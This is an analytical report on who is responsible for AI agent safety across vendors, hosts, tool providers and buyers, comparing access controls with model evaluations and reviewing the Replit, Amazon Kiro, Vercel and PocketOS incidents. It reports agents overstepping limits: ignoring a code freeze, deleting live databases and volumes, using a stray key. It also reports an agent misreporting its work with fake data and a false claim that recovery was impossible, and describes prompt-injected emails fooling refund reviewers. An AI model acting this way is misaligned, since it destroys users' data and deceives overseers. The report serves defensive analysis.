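# Who Is Responsible for the Safety of AI Agents: Vendor Controls and Model Evaluation in the Supply Chain

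## Who supplies an AI agent, and two ways to check its safety

An AI agent is a system in which a model, usually a large language model, chooses and carries out actions through software tools, with limited human input. Businesses use agents to answer customers, write code, screen transactions and update records. Few build an agent from scratch. A model developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google trains the model. An agent vendor builds software around the model and sells the result, and a buyer connects it to its own accounts and data and runs it. Other companies rent out the computers and supply the tools. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, warns in *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) that with so many parties involved, it becomes increasingly difficult to determine who is responsible for a failure.

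To check whether an agent is safe, a buyer can look at what it can access and do, or at how its model tends to behave. People often treat evidence of one as evidence of the other. To illustrate the difference, suppose an online shop buys a customer-service agent that reads customers' emails and issues refunds.

### One refund, five companies

Suppose the vendor builds its agent on Anthropic's model Claude and rents the model through Amazon Bedrock, a service on which Amazon Web Services (AWS) hosts models from several developers. The shop takes card payments through Stripe. A customer emails that a $40 mug arrived broken. The vendor's software adds its own instructions and the order record to the email and sends everything to the model on AWS's computers. The model returns text that includes a request to refund $40. The vendor's software turns this request into a command to Stripe and attaches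 a key, a long password that identifies the shop's account. Stripe then sends the money back. Ordinary software handles every step after the model's output and can block the refund.

Anthropic sees none of this. AWS copies each developer's software into accounts that the developer cannot enter, so developers have no access to prompts, outputs or logs, according to AWS's *Data protection*. How much AWS itself keeps depends on the model. Under AWS's *Data retention*, it stores nothing from Claude Opus 4.8, but users of Claude Fable 5, 5.1 or 5.2 must normally let AWS keep prompts and outputs for up to 30 days and let its reviewers read them. Anthropic requires this review as a condition of access but does not receive the content. These terms change quickly. In June 2026 AWS still required users of certain models to let it share their data with the developer, so a buyer who checked that summer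 would have the wrong answer by winter. AWS may also run automated checks for breaches of its own or the developer's usage rules, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, but these would be unlikely to flag a mistaken $40 refund.

The vendor sees the email and the model's answer, writes the instructions, and can put a check of its own in front of the command to Stripe. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, point out that firms in this middle position are often smaller and less technically capable than model developers, yet they adapt the model for the setting where harm actually occurs. (They call the firm in the middle the "deployer", a word that the law often uses for the buyer.)

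Stripe receives a refund request without the email that led to it, but still has the strictest limits. Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments* describes two that apply whatever the model produces: refunds cannot total more than the original charge, and the money can go only to the original payment method. These limits matter because a card refund can be cancelled only for a short period, if at all.

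The shop can add its own limits. It can tag a key as belonging to an autonomous agent, and Stripe's *API keys* gives processing refunds as an example of such an agent's work. Under Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals*, a refund requested with a tagged key waits by default until a designated reviewer approves it, and the request lapses after 14 days without approval. The shop's administrators can narrow this rule to refunds above a certain amount or to sudden bursts of requests, block refunds outright, or delete the rule. *Configure account rules* (2025) describes a similar approval step for refunds above a threshold at Checkout.com, another payment company.

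| Company | Sees | Can change | Can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer (Anthropic) | Its own test results | The model, in its next version | No single refund |
| Cloud host (AWS) | Prompts and outputs, where the model's terms let it keep them | Which models it offers, and on what terms | The vendor's use of the model |
| Agent vendor | Emails, instructions, model outputs | Instructions, choice of model, built-in checks | Any refund, before the command leaves its software |
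| Payment tool (Stripe) | Amount, payment, key, any stated reason | The limits and approval features on offer | Any refund that breaks a limit or rule |
| Buyer (the shop) | Orders, refunds, complaints | Key, permissions, approval rules | Any refund it reviews, or the whole agent |

No row of the table covers the whole path. In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh (2026) describe a customer-service chatbot with much the same supply chain. They find that each party typically sees and controls the part it manages, and that usually nobody can observe all the parts together.

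### Controls and evaluations

An access control is a limit, enforced outside the model, on the data and accounts an agent can reach and the actions it can take. Stripe's *Restricted API keys* describes one example, a key whose permission the shop sets to None, Read or Write for each kind of resource. The refund agent needs Write permission for refunds, but it does not need to change the bank account into which Stripe pays the shop's takings.

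An operational control is a practice that governs the agent while it runs, such as human approval, logging, monitoring, change management or shutdown. The shop uses operational controls when a reviewer approves a refund and when it cancels the agent's key, which stops any software using that key from issuing refunds. Buyers often learn about a vendor's controls from a SOC 2 report, an accountant's report on whether a service company's controls meet set criteria.

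Model evaluation means testing how a model behaves or what it can do, apart from any one buyer's deployment. Agent-level evaluation means testing the model together with the agent's instructions, tools, permissions and safeguards. For the shop, that could mean sending the agent several thousand invented emails while it is connected to a Stripe sandbox, a test environment that simulates refunds without moving money.

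A good model evaluation does not replace a test of the agent. In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft whose lead author once headed the US national bank regulator, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) argue that assessments should cover the deployment, meaning a specific model, software, tools, credentials and environment, run by a specific institution. The same product poses a different risk with read-only credentials in a sandbox than with live credentials. They accept that a vendor's test results can reduce what the buyer still has to show, but a result for a product is "never a substitute" for evidence about the deployment. They are promoting a standard record of that evidence, so they benefit if readers accept that product results are not enough. The argument holds even without their proposal, because no test that Anthropic runs can show which permissions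 the shop gave its key.

### What a buyer can inspect and what it has to sample

A permission check gives the same result every time. If the agent's key has only Read permission for refunds, Stripe will refuse every request to issue a refund, however persuasive the email was. Anyone with access to the account can look up the setting, and Stripe's *API permissions reference* lists the permission each type of request needs. The buyer still has to check the live setting. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a policy that specifies read-only access while the credential in use can write.

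Model behaviour, by contrast, can vary between runs of the same task. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, gave 15 models the same tasks five times each. One of their two test sets simulates customer service, including refunds. Where the provider allowed it, they set the models' "temperature" to zero, which removes the deliberate randomness from the choice of words. Results still varied, for reasons such as rounding in the arithmetic and the load on the server. They scored consistency on each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36. Consistency was low to modest for every model. The newest models they tested, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are no longer the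 newest available, but two years of releases had brought only small gains in overall reliability.

Sampling works because averages vary less than single cases. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) ran 100 simulated complaints five times with each of three models, and the overall scores barely changed between runs. Rare events need far larger samples, though. Suppose the shop's agent handles 3,000 test emails without making a harmful refund. An agent that makes one harmful refund per 1,000 emails would pass that test about one time in 20. If the test emails resemble real ones, the shop can therefore be fairly confident only that its agent's rate is no higher than one in 1,000.

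Controls also differ from evaluations in that they limit what can happen, while evaluations only measure what tends to happen. An agent that scored 99.9% yesterday can issue a wrong refund today as easily as it could before the test, so the test protects the shop only if the shop acts on the result.

The division is less clear for operational controls. Human reviewers and model-based filters are both controls, but a tired reviewer gives different answers on different days, as does a model-based filter, so buyers have to sample their decisions too.

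### Counting harmful actions

A simple formula puts the two kinds of evidence together:

**expected harmful actions = actions × chance the model attempts harm × chance the controls miss it**

"Attempts harm" implies no intent here. A muddled refund counts as much as a fraudulent one.

Suppose the shop's agent takes 20,000 actions a month, the model attempts something harmful once in every 1,000 actions, and the controls stop 90% of those attempts. On average, there will be 20 harmful attempts a month, and two will get through. If the attempts arise independently, about one month in seven will have no harmful actions and about one in 20 will have five or more, so a clean first month is weak evidence that the agent is safe.

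If the vendor switches to a better model that attempts harm once in every 2,000 actions, attempts fall to ten and one gets through. The shop could get the same result by keeping the old model and raising the share of attempts that its controls stop from 90% to 95%, because that halves the share they miss. Doing both would bring the number that get through down to 0.5, and keeping the old model with controls that stop 99% would bring it down to 0.2.

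The total doesn't show whether the model or the controls are keeping harm low. Another shop with no controls, whose model attempts harm once in 10,000 actions, would also have two harmful actions a month. If a model update raised that rate back to one in 1,000, the shop would have 20. This is a good reason to log attempts and blocked attempts separately, as Hsu and colleagues recommend.

The formula also gives a $4 mistake the same weight as a $4,000 mistake. Rabanser and colleagues multiply the chance of a violation by its average severity. They keep this safety score out of their overall reliability average because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time but does catastrophic damage the other 1% could otherwise look fine. An approval threshold on large refunds mainly reduces severity. It may keep each bad refund small while barely changing how many there are.

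### When multiplying gives the wrong answer

Multiplying 20 attempts by a 10% miss rate assumes that the controls catch these attempts as often as they caught the ones used to measure the 90% catch rate. That assumption is wrong when the model and the control fail for the same reason.

Prompt injection, the obvious case, is text placed in material an agent reads that causes it to follow an outsider's instructions. Suppose five of the month's 20 attempts come from emails containing such text, which leads the agent to request a refund and write a convincing reason for it. Stripe lets software attach a reason to an approval request, and a reviewer who reads that reason without opening the email approves the refund. If the controls miss all five of these attempts and still stop 90% of the other 15, the shop ends the month with 6.5 harmful refunds on average, more than three times the estimate.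 The formula still works if the miss rate comes from attempts of the same kind, but a rate measured on honest mistakes is a poor guide to how many attacks the controls will miss.

A better model can even weaken a control. At one harmful attempt in 10,000, a reviewer who checks all 20,000 actions sees two bad ones a month and soon stops expecting any. Hsu and colleagues draw on extensive automation research, which finds that people who supervise a competent system become slow and disengaged and approve by reflex. Where this is visible in the logs, they would class the agent as more autonomous than its settings suggest. Their test is to insert harmless but wrong proposals and count how many the reviewer catches, which also measures the miss rate directly. They also warn that on platforms where a company builds many agents, one over-broad permission template creates the same vulnerability in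 all of them, and checking any single agent's records would not reveal it.

Parts that work properly on their own can also combine badly. Neumann and Singh imagine a workplace support chatbot. An employee types that they feel overwhelmed, and a database supplies their recent messages about deadlines and late nights. A separate service then classifies the case as a crisis, and the company ends up with a formal report on ordinary stress. Separate tests of the database, the classifier and the model could easily miss this problem.

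An agent can also cause harm while staying within its permissions. Whether a customer lies or tells the truth about a broken mug, Stripe receives the same request, with the right card, the right amount and a valid key. Permission checks therefore miss every false claim below the approval threshold, and only the model's judgement or the vendor's instructions can prevent the loss. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model in a customer-service test by Rabanser and colleagues, although the most recent models committed far fewer violations overall.

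An agent can also do harm through what it says. *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the toilet-paper company Who Gives A Crap suspended its AI agent in July 2026. An email with a typo had told a customer that $69.50 would now buy 24 rolls, when the company meant 48. The customer asked about it, and the agent confirmed the false price. Answering questions about prices was the agent's job, so there was no permission the company could withhold, and its remaining control was to switch the agent off. Wrong answers can also cost a company money. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* recounts *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for its chatbot's wrong advice about bereavement fares.

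### Four meanings of "responsible"

Suppose the shop's administrator deletes the default approval rule, and the agent then refunds $900 on orders that had arrived intact. The question of who is responsible can mean who caused the loss, who could have prevented it, who had a duty to prevent it, or who pays for it.

Several parties contributed to the loss. The model produced the refund requests, the vendor wrote instructions that allowed them, and the shop removed the rule that would have held them. The shop could have prevented the loss by keeping the rule, and the vendor could have prevented it by building in a check. Anthropic could have trained a more careful model, but it had no way to stop these refunds.

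Duties come from contracts, industry frameworks and law, and suppliers tend to assign them to their customers. Stripe notes that anyone who holds a key can take any action the key allows, including refunds, and its agreements make the account holder responsible for keeping keys secure. AWS makes its customer responsible for whatever the model generates. In this example, AWS's customer is the vendor and Stripe's is the shop, so the two suppliers give different companies duties related to the same refund. The $900 leaves the shop's balance whoever was at fault. Whether the shop gets any of it back depends on its contract with the vendor and on the courts.

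Reed and colleagues want to bring these meanings closer together. They write about regulated businesses such as banks, and would keep the business that uses the AI primarily responsible while also assigning responsibility to suppliers according to what each contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. They argue that the buyer cannot know about all the risks. Suppliers keep knowledge of risks to themselves, probably for commercial reasons, or may not realise that they have created a risk, and some risks may appear only once the parts run together. This argument is fairly weak for the $900, which a default setting would have held for review. It is much stronger for the wrong answer about the price of toilet paper, because no setting on the buyer's side would have caught it, and the developer and the vendor know far more than the buyer about how often the model makes such mistakes.

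## Replit, Amazon and Vercel: incidents where access decided the damage

The refund example assumed that the shop knew what its agent could reach, but people often get this wrong. In July 2025 a software founder discovered that his test data and his live data shared one database. That December an Amazon engineer's coding agent caused an outage, and the company said the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". In April 2026 the hosting company Vercel disclosed a breach that had come through an AI tool it had never bought. Most of the evidence comes from people with a stake in who gets the blame, so it helps to compare their accounts.

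### Replit: a code freeze that existed only in the chat

Replit sells an online workspace where an AI agent builds and runs software from plain-English requests, a practice called vibe coding. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, spent more than 100 hours building an app with it and posted about it as he went. By the eighth day he was complaining that the agent covered up bugs with fake data and fake reports, according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*. The agent then deleted the app's production database, which held its live data. SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles.

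Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody changes the software, and according to SaaStr he warned the agent eleven times in capital letters not to change anything. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent later admitted to running unauthorised commands and to "panicking" when database queries came back empty. This confession made headlines, but it is poor evidence of the cause, because a model answering an upset user can produce a plausible apology whatever actually happened.

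The agent's access explains more of the damage. The freeze was a chat message that didn't change the agent's credentials, so the agent could still write to the database. SaaStr says Replit's design made it impossible to enforce a real freeze. The agent also ran its experiments in the live database. PulseAugur quotes Replit's announcement of the later fix, which confirms that Replit's apps had until then used a single database for both experiments and live data. SaaStr's only admission of fault is that it never imagined this arrangement.

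The agent also told Lemkin, falsely, that a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier state, would not work. He tried one anyway and got the data back. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback feature that covered database changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the agent had lacked access to the right internal documents. The agent needed no permissions to make this false claim, as with the false toilet-paper price. The claim was a separate failure from the deletion, and potentially a worse one, because a more trusting user might have given up on data that was still recoverable.

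| Question | Replit, July 2025 |
|---|---|
| What did the model do? | Deleted a live database during a freeze, then wrongly ruled out recovery |
| Which permission made it possible? | Write access to a database shared by testing and live use |
| Who granted it? | Replit, by default |
| Who could have limited it? | Replit; Lemkin only by keeping real data out of the app |
| Who bore the loss? | SaaStr, mostly in time, since Lemkin recovered the data |
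| Would a model evaluation have warned the buyer? | Partly, if it tested obedience to "stop" over long sessions |
| Would a check of controls have warned the buyer? | Yes |

The agent had already broken Lemkin's freeze, which in effect was a small evaluation and gave him good reason to doubt that it would obey the next warning. He had not checked the database, which he could have done in about a minute by adding an invented record while testing and looking for it in the live app.

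Masad wrote that such a deletion "should never be possible" and promised changes within days. Replit gave the agent access to the product's documentation on 1 August and made test and live databases easier to tell apart (Replit, 2025). On 5 September, it added Plan mode, in which the agent discusses changes without making them (Replit, 2025). SaaStr doubts that such a mode enforces a freeze.

Separating the test database from the production database matters most. Replit's *Production Databases* now states that the agent cannot modify the production database and that users can restore it to an earlier point in time. But when a user publishes a new version of the app, Replit applies any changes the agent has made to the test database's structure, including deleted columns and tables, to the production database. An agent could therefore still destroy live data if the user doesn't properly check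 the preview Replit offers before publishing.

### Amazon: what happened in December

AWS, the cloud host in the refund example, also makes a coding agent called Kiro, which its own engineers use. In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending, went down in one region. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times (*Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, 20 February 2026) that engineers had let Kiro make changes, that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and that the interruption lasted 13 hours. Employees also said that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the person running them. The engineers had also skipped the approval from a second person that such changes would normally need.

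Amazon replied publicly the next day, blaming "user error", specifically a misconfigured role (a bundle of permissions that AWS attaches to a person or program). It argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It described the event as extremely limited, affecting one service in one of 39 regions, and said no customers had asked about it. Amazon still added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production systems.

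The two sides disagree about one fact, which is whether a second event affected AWS. Several employees told the newspaper that this was the second recent disruption in which an AI tool played a central part. Amazon first replied that "in both instances" the cause was user error, and that the second had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. In its published reply, Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". These statements can both be true if something broke but customers never saw it. In March the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* repeated the claim of at least two incidents.

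| Question | Amazon Kiro, December 2025 |
|---|---|
| What did the model do? | Chose to delete and rebuild a live environment, according to the newspaper's sources |
| Which permission made it possible? | An engineer's overly broad role, which Kiro inherited |
| Who granted it? | AWS |
| Who could have limited it? | AWS, through a narrower role or a required second approval |
| Who bore the loss? | AWS, and customers who could not see their costs |
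| Would a model evaluation have warned the buyer? | Partly, if it tested how often Kiro chooses drastic repairs |
| Would a check of controls have warned the buyer? | Yes, if it compared the live role with the intended one |

### User error or agent error?

Amazon and the newspaper give mostly the same account of what caused the December outage. The newspaper also reports the inherited permissions and the missing approval. Amazon does not deny that Kiro made the change, and only calls it a "coincidence" that AI tools were involved. In terms of the expected-harm formula, Amazon focuses on the chance that controls miss a harmful action, while the newspaper's sources focus mainly on the chance that the model attempts one, and both must happen for harm to occur.

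If AWS had given the engineer a narrower role, Kiro could not have carried out the deletion. The broad role would also have done no harm that day if Kiro had chosen a less destructive repair. The two explanations are compatible, so the misconfigured role does not show that the cause was "not AI", as Amazon said.

Amazon's stronger argument is that a person could have made the same mistake. That is surely true, but the risk also depends on how often people and agents make it. Suppose engineers with this role wrongly delete a live environment once in 100,000 changes, and an agent does so once in 1,000. Handing the work to the agent would make such outages 100 times as likely, even though Amazon could still correctly say that the role was misconfigured and that a manual change could cause the same outage. These rates are invented, and the true ones might favour the agent. Amazon told the newspaper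 it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but supporting a claim of coincidence requires comparing the rates.

It also isn't obvious who the "user" was. An engineer ran Kiro, somebody configured the role, and AWS let the agent inherit the engineer's permissions. Amazon told the newspaper that Kiro requests authorisation by default before taking any action. Neither account establishes whether it did so in December, or what the engineer saw if it did. "User error" could mean careless approval or careless administration, which have different remedies.

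All of these people worked for Amazon, which was both the agent's vendor and its buyer, so calling the incident "user error" did not change who paid. Amazon also sells Kiro to others. If the same thing happened at a customer, calling it "user error" would blame the customer for the whole failure, including any part caused by how Kiro chooses repairs. Whether the customer would then have to pay depends on the contract.

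The dispute returned in March 2026, after a run of outages at Amazon's retail website, a separate business from AWS. According to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), a briefing note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors and described safeguards for some new uses as "not yet fully established". Fortune (2026), citing CNBC, reports that somebody deleted the reference to AI before the meeting. Amazon maintained that only one of the incidents involved AI, and blamed its systems for letting a user error do more damage than it should have.

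That explanation is more useful than "user error" alone, because it includes the company's role in deciding how far a mistake can spread. But permissions may not be the whole problem. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, links the retail outages to "inaccurate advice" that an AI agent had taken from an old wiki. An engineer who follows bad advice can cause an outage even if the agent has no access to the system that fails. Senior engineers can catch such mistakes at sign-off, but only if they know the advice is wrong.

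### Vercel: a breach without a misbehaving model

Vercel hosts websites and apps for other companies. Its customers store settings there called environment variables, which often include database passwords and keys for other services. In April 2026, Vercel (2026) disclosed that an attacker had read some of these variables. The attack had started at Context.ai, a small AI company whose product a Vercel employee used.

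Agents in the product, AI Office Suite, built documents and spreadsheets and could act in a user's other applications. To do the latter, the product needed OAuth tokens, which let one service act in a user's account at another without the password. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and chose "Allow All". Vercel's settings appear to have let a single employee grant such broad access to the company's Google Workspace, which holds its shared email and documents.

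The security company Trend Micro traces the Vercel breach to about February 2026, when password-stealing malware infected Context.ai. In March, Context.ai noticed an intruder in its cloud systems, hired investigators, notified one customer and shut the product down. It learned only in April, with information from Vercel, that the intruder had probably also taken users' OAuth tokens. The intruder took over a Vercel employee's Google account and then their Vercel account, moved into Vercel's internal systems and decrypted customers' environment variables.

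The variables were those that customers had not marked as "sensitive", but customers had not always marked the ones that mattered. Vercel told customers to treat any unmarked keys and passwords as exposed and replace them, and warned that deleting a project would not make its keys safe. It first identified a limited group of affected customers, later found a few more accounts, and closed the incident only on 16 October. Somebody using the name of the hacking group ShinyHunters offered the data for $2 million, according to The Hacker News (2026).

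| Question | Vercel and Context.ai, April 2026 |
|---|---|
| What did the model do? | Nothing, in any published account of the attack |
| Which permission made it possible? | An "Allow All" token for an employee's work account |
| Who granted it? | The employee, under settings that Vercel controlled |
| Who could have limited it? | Vercel, the employee, or Context.ai by asking for less |
| Who bore the loss? | Vercel, and customers who had to replace their keys |
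| Would a model evaluation have warned the buyer? | No |
| Would a check of controls have warned the buyer? | Yes, if it covered apps that employees had connected themselves |

Even if the model inside the Office Suite had passed every test of honesty and resistance to prompt injection, the attacker would still have had the token. The agent product was dangerous here because it held access on its users' behalf, which was useful to a thief even when no agent was running. An ordinary calendar app with the same permissions would have been just as useful to the attacker. But people have a reason to grant agents wide permissions, because an agent is more useful when it can act in every application without asking.

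As with Amazon, the two companies emphasise different causes, and both were necessary. Vercel says the incident originated with a compromise of Context.ai. Context.ai replies that Vercel was never its customer and that Vercel's settings permitted the grant. Both are right, but Vercel's settings matter more for other buyers, because a company can stop staff from connecting unapproved apps to its accounts but can't inspect the security of every small software firm they might try.

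An ordinary vendor review would probably have missed Context.ai because it did not count as Vercel's vendor. *Not A Vendor, Still A Breach*, by the research firm Forrester, calls this a "definition gap". Any process that starts with a purchase request has the same weakness. A list of the outside apps that hold tokens for company accounts would have included the Office Suite, whether or not Vercel had paid for it.

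Vercel's customers, a further step away, had no dealings with Context.ai and could hardly have known that it mattered to them. They could have protected their keys from this theft by marking them as sensitive. Vercel has since promised stronger defaults for these settings. Defaults matter a lot here, as they did with Replit's single database, because few customers look for a risk they have not heard of.

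### PocketOS: access that nobody gave the agent

An incident at PocketOS, which makes booking software for car-rental firms, complicates the pattern. On 24 April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding agent Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in a test environment when it ran into a problem with a login credential. It tried to solve this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.

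The agent needed a key to delete the volume, and it found one in an unrelated file. Crane explains in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that he had created the key only to add and remove web domains and did not know it could delete data. The agent deleted the live volume in nine seconds, and the recent backups appeared to be lost with it. The next morning, rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping them rebuild the bookings from Stripe payments, calendars and emails.

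Crane wrote that post before Railway recovered the data, and he was angry with both Cursor and Railway. Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The two accounts largely agree on what happened, but Crane complains that every Railway key has full powers, while Abdelwahab replies that narrower keys existed, including ones limited to a single project. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating keys did not make the choice obvious.

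Both have a point. According to Abdelwahab, Railway's workspace and project keys limit where the holder can act, but only its OAuth option, meant for outside apps, limits which actions the holder can take. A key confined to the right project might therefore still have been able to delete that project's data, which is broad access for a job involving web domains.

| Question | PocketOS, April 2026 |
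|---|---|
| What did the model do? | Searched for a key and deleted a live storage volume without asking |
| Which permission made it possible? | An account-wide Railway key in a file the agent could read |
| Who granted it? | Crane created the key, but not for the agent |
| Who could have limited it? | Crane, Railway, or Cursor by blocking the command |
| Who bore the loss? | PocketOS and the rental firms, even though the data came back |
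| Would a model evaluation have warned the buyer? | Partly, if it tested whether the agent uses keys it happens to find |
| Would a check of controls have warned the buyer? | Yes, if it searched for stray keys and tested what they could do |

In the Replit and Amazon cases, the agent used access that came with its job, but nobody had assigned the PocketOS agent the key it used. A list of the permissions PocketOS had granted its agent would have looked reasonable and would not have shown the danger. A buyer needs to know what access the agent can find as well as what it has been given, which means searching every folder the agent can read for passwords and keys.

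Crane emphasizes that he was paying for what he considered the best model on the market and had given it explicit safety rules. Like Lemkin's instructions in capital letters, those rules were text for the model to read, and the agent broke them. Crane also reports that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, answered his first complaint with "We have evals for this." Abdelwahab describes such tests for Railway's built-in agent. If Cooper meant those, they covered a different agent with different tools, and Crane could not have learned much from them about Cursor with a key to Railway's API.

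The most convincing remedy was a simple change at Railway, which now delays deletions requested by programs as well as those made on its website. The website already held deletions for 48 hours so that people could undo them, but the same command from a program took effect immediately. Tom's Hardware reads Railway's post as an admission of some blame. The delay works whether the command comes from an agent acting in error, a careless engineer or a thief. It also makes the argument over user error less urgent, at least for deletions, because people can undo the mistake before they settle who was at fault.

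### What the news leaves out

The controls failed in all four cases, but that pattern partly reflects which incidents get reported. Suppose agents at 100 companies each try to delete a live database, and at 95 of them the agent's credentials don't allow it. The press can report at most five deletions, all by agents with too much access, even though the controls worked 95% of the time. Good model behaviour also goes unreported, such as when an agent finds a stray key and asks before using it.

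Publicity also depends on who suffers the damage. Lemkin was already posting about his project, and Crane wanted other customers to hear about Railway. Vercel needed its customers to change their keys. The December outage at AWS became public only because employees talked to a newspaper two months later. Some published accounts are hard to verify. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes an agent that deleted about 48,000 live files, but it relies on a Reddit post that the poster has since deleted.

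Larger collections of incidents have the same problem. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage with no attacker involved. In 65 of them, the damage came from deleted data. Cyera's researchers reviewed 7,246 public reports from September 2023 to May 2026, of which 344 concerned companies, according to RIAMO's *ИИ-агенты навредили компаниям в 188 случаях без взлома*, a Russian news report on the study. Cyera sells software for controlling AI agents, so it benefits if buyers worry about such damage.

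The study found that the agent nearly always had access to a command line or a code repository, and did not ask for confirmation before running dangerous commands. But coding agents that never harm anyone usually have a command line too, so judging how much the access matters would require comparing how common it is in both groups. Cyera also estimates that mandatory human approval of irreversible actions would have prevented most of the 344 cases. This is plausible for an agent that deletes something once a month, but less so for one that asks for approval 50 times a day, because people stop reading requests that come that often.

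The individual cases still show how the damage could have been prevented. A separate database would have protected Lemkin's records from that command, and a 48-hour delay would have spared the rental firms the disruption that Saturday. But we can't tell from these cases how often agents do such things, or whether better models or tighter permissions would prevent more harm per dollar. To find out, someone would have to count the attempts that controls blocked and the times an agent stopped to ask. Any such records are in the logs of vendors and buyers.

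## The AI Agent Index: what thirty products disclose

Few buyers can read a vendor's logs before they buy, so most have to start with what the vendor publishes. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected this material for 30 prominent agents. It found that most vendors name security standards they meet, but few publish results from testing the agent itself. Replit's agent, Kiro and Cursor, which featured in three of the incidents above, were candidates for the index but were not included.

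### Thirty products, 45 fields each

The AI Agent Index selected 30 products from 95 candidates. A product qualified if it could pursue a goal over several steps with little supervision, was open to the public, worked off the shelf and was general-purpose. An agent sold only for handling refunds would be too specialized. The product or its developer also had to be prominent, for example through a company valuation of at least $1 billion. The 30 include 12 chat products, five products that mainly operate a web browser, and 13 "enterprise" platforms, on which businesses set up agents for their own work.

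According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, seven of the authors filled in 45 fields for each product, or 1,350 in all. They used only information that was public by 31 December 2025 and did not test the products. They divided the work by field rather than by product, which helps keep the judgements comparable. A second annotator reviewed every entry, and the annotators settled 37 discrepancies by discussion.

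Each company had four weeks to correct its draft entry. Only 23% had responded by publication, and four of the 30 entries received substantive comments. So for most of the empty fields, the company has not confirmed that there was nothing to find.

*Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, a University of Cambridge press release from February 2026, gives 198 fields with no public information. That count has since risen to 227 on the AI Agent Index website. The website still carries the 2025 edition, so its entries describe products as they were almost a year ago.

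### Many certificates, few test results

Eight of the fields for each product concern safety, including guardrails, sandboxing (running the agent in a closed-off environment), internal tests, outside tests and known incidents. Across the 30 products, 133 of these 240 fields are empty. Twenty-five products have no disclosed results from internal safety tests, and 23 have no information on outside testing. Only five have no documented compliance standard, such as SOC 2 or the international information security standard ISO 27001. Four of those five come from Chinese companies, which may comply without saying so publicly.

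Staufer and colleagues report that browser agents have the largest share of empty safety fields, at 64%, followed by enterprise agents at 63%. They appear to have swapped these two labels, because the 64% is 67 of 104 fields, and at eight fields per product that makes 13 products, the number of enterprise platforms. Both groups have a much larger share of empty fields than chat products, at 43%.

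Enterprise platforms mostly treat safety as compliance and data security. HubSpot, which sells software for managing sales and customer records, is typical. Its *Breeze Agents* page, for customers who want to check its agents' security, lists the same three security frameworks for all 14 agents it covers, from the one that answers customers to the one that suggests blog topics. One of the three is a list of the main risks in language-model software, including prompt injection. But the page has no test results, so a buyer can't tell from it how often prompt injection works on an agent.

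A vendor's compliance badges may also represent fewer separate checks than their number suggests, because some rely on evidence from others. HubSpot, for example, has a July 2026 verification report under the EU Cloud CoC, a European data-protection code for cloud services. Providers can demonstrate compliance with this code by citing audits and certificates they already hold.

The index records more certificates than test results partly because of how the researchers defined its fields. They accepted a company's own claim to meet a standard for the compliance field, but required scope, procedures and results for the testing fields. They also did not count general compliance audits as outside testing. If they had required the contents of SOC 2 reports, the compliance field would probably have been mostly empty too, because vendors usually share those reports only under a confidentiality agreement.

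On the other hand, Staufer and colleagues seem to count system cards generously. A system card is a developer's published report on tests, limits and safeguards, and they list four agents as having their own: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. But the results they cite for Claude Code come from the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a model that the product can run on. Gemini 2.5 Computer Use is itself a model and is not named among the 30 products.

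### What an empty field can mean

Most vendors publish little hard evidence about their agents' capabilities or safety. Vendors report capability benchmark scores for nine of the 30 products and disclose internal safety results for five. That difference is smaller than the Cambridge press release suggests when it describes developers as sharing plenty of data on what their agents can do while "withholding" evidence about safety.

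"Withholding" also implies that the evidence exists, which the Index cannot show. Its label "None found" means only that the researchers found nothing public. The vendor may have run no tests, kept bad results private, or shared its results only with buyers who sign a confidentiality agreement. Vendors can also have a good reason for secrecy. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) omits the details of specific attacks to avoid helping future attackers, though that is a much weaker reason to omit how often attacks succeed.

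Leon Staufer, who led the project, suspects that the tests often don't exist. In Free Malaysia Today's *Crucial safety info missing on AI ‘agents’* (2026), Staufer argues that evaluations should fit the context in which people use an agent, but that this is very hard and nobody outside the very big AI companies does it. This is plausible, particularly for smaller vendors that depend on somebody else's model. But a survey of public documents can't establish what companies do in private, and few replied.

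Disclosure doesn't measure safety either. A vendor that publishes a high failure rate has a fuller entry than one that tests thoroughly and publishes nothing, though the first vendor's agent may be more dangerous.

### ChatGPT Agent, Comet and Breeze

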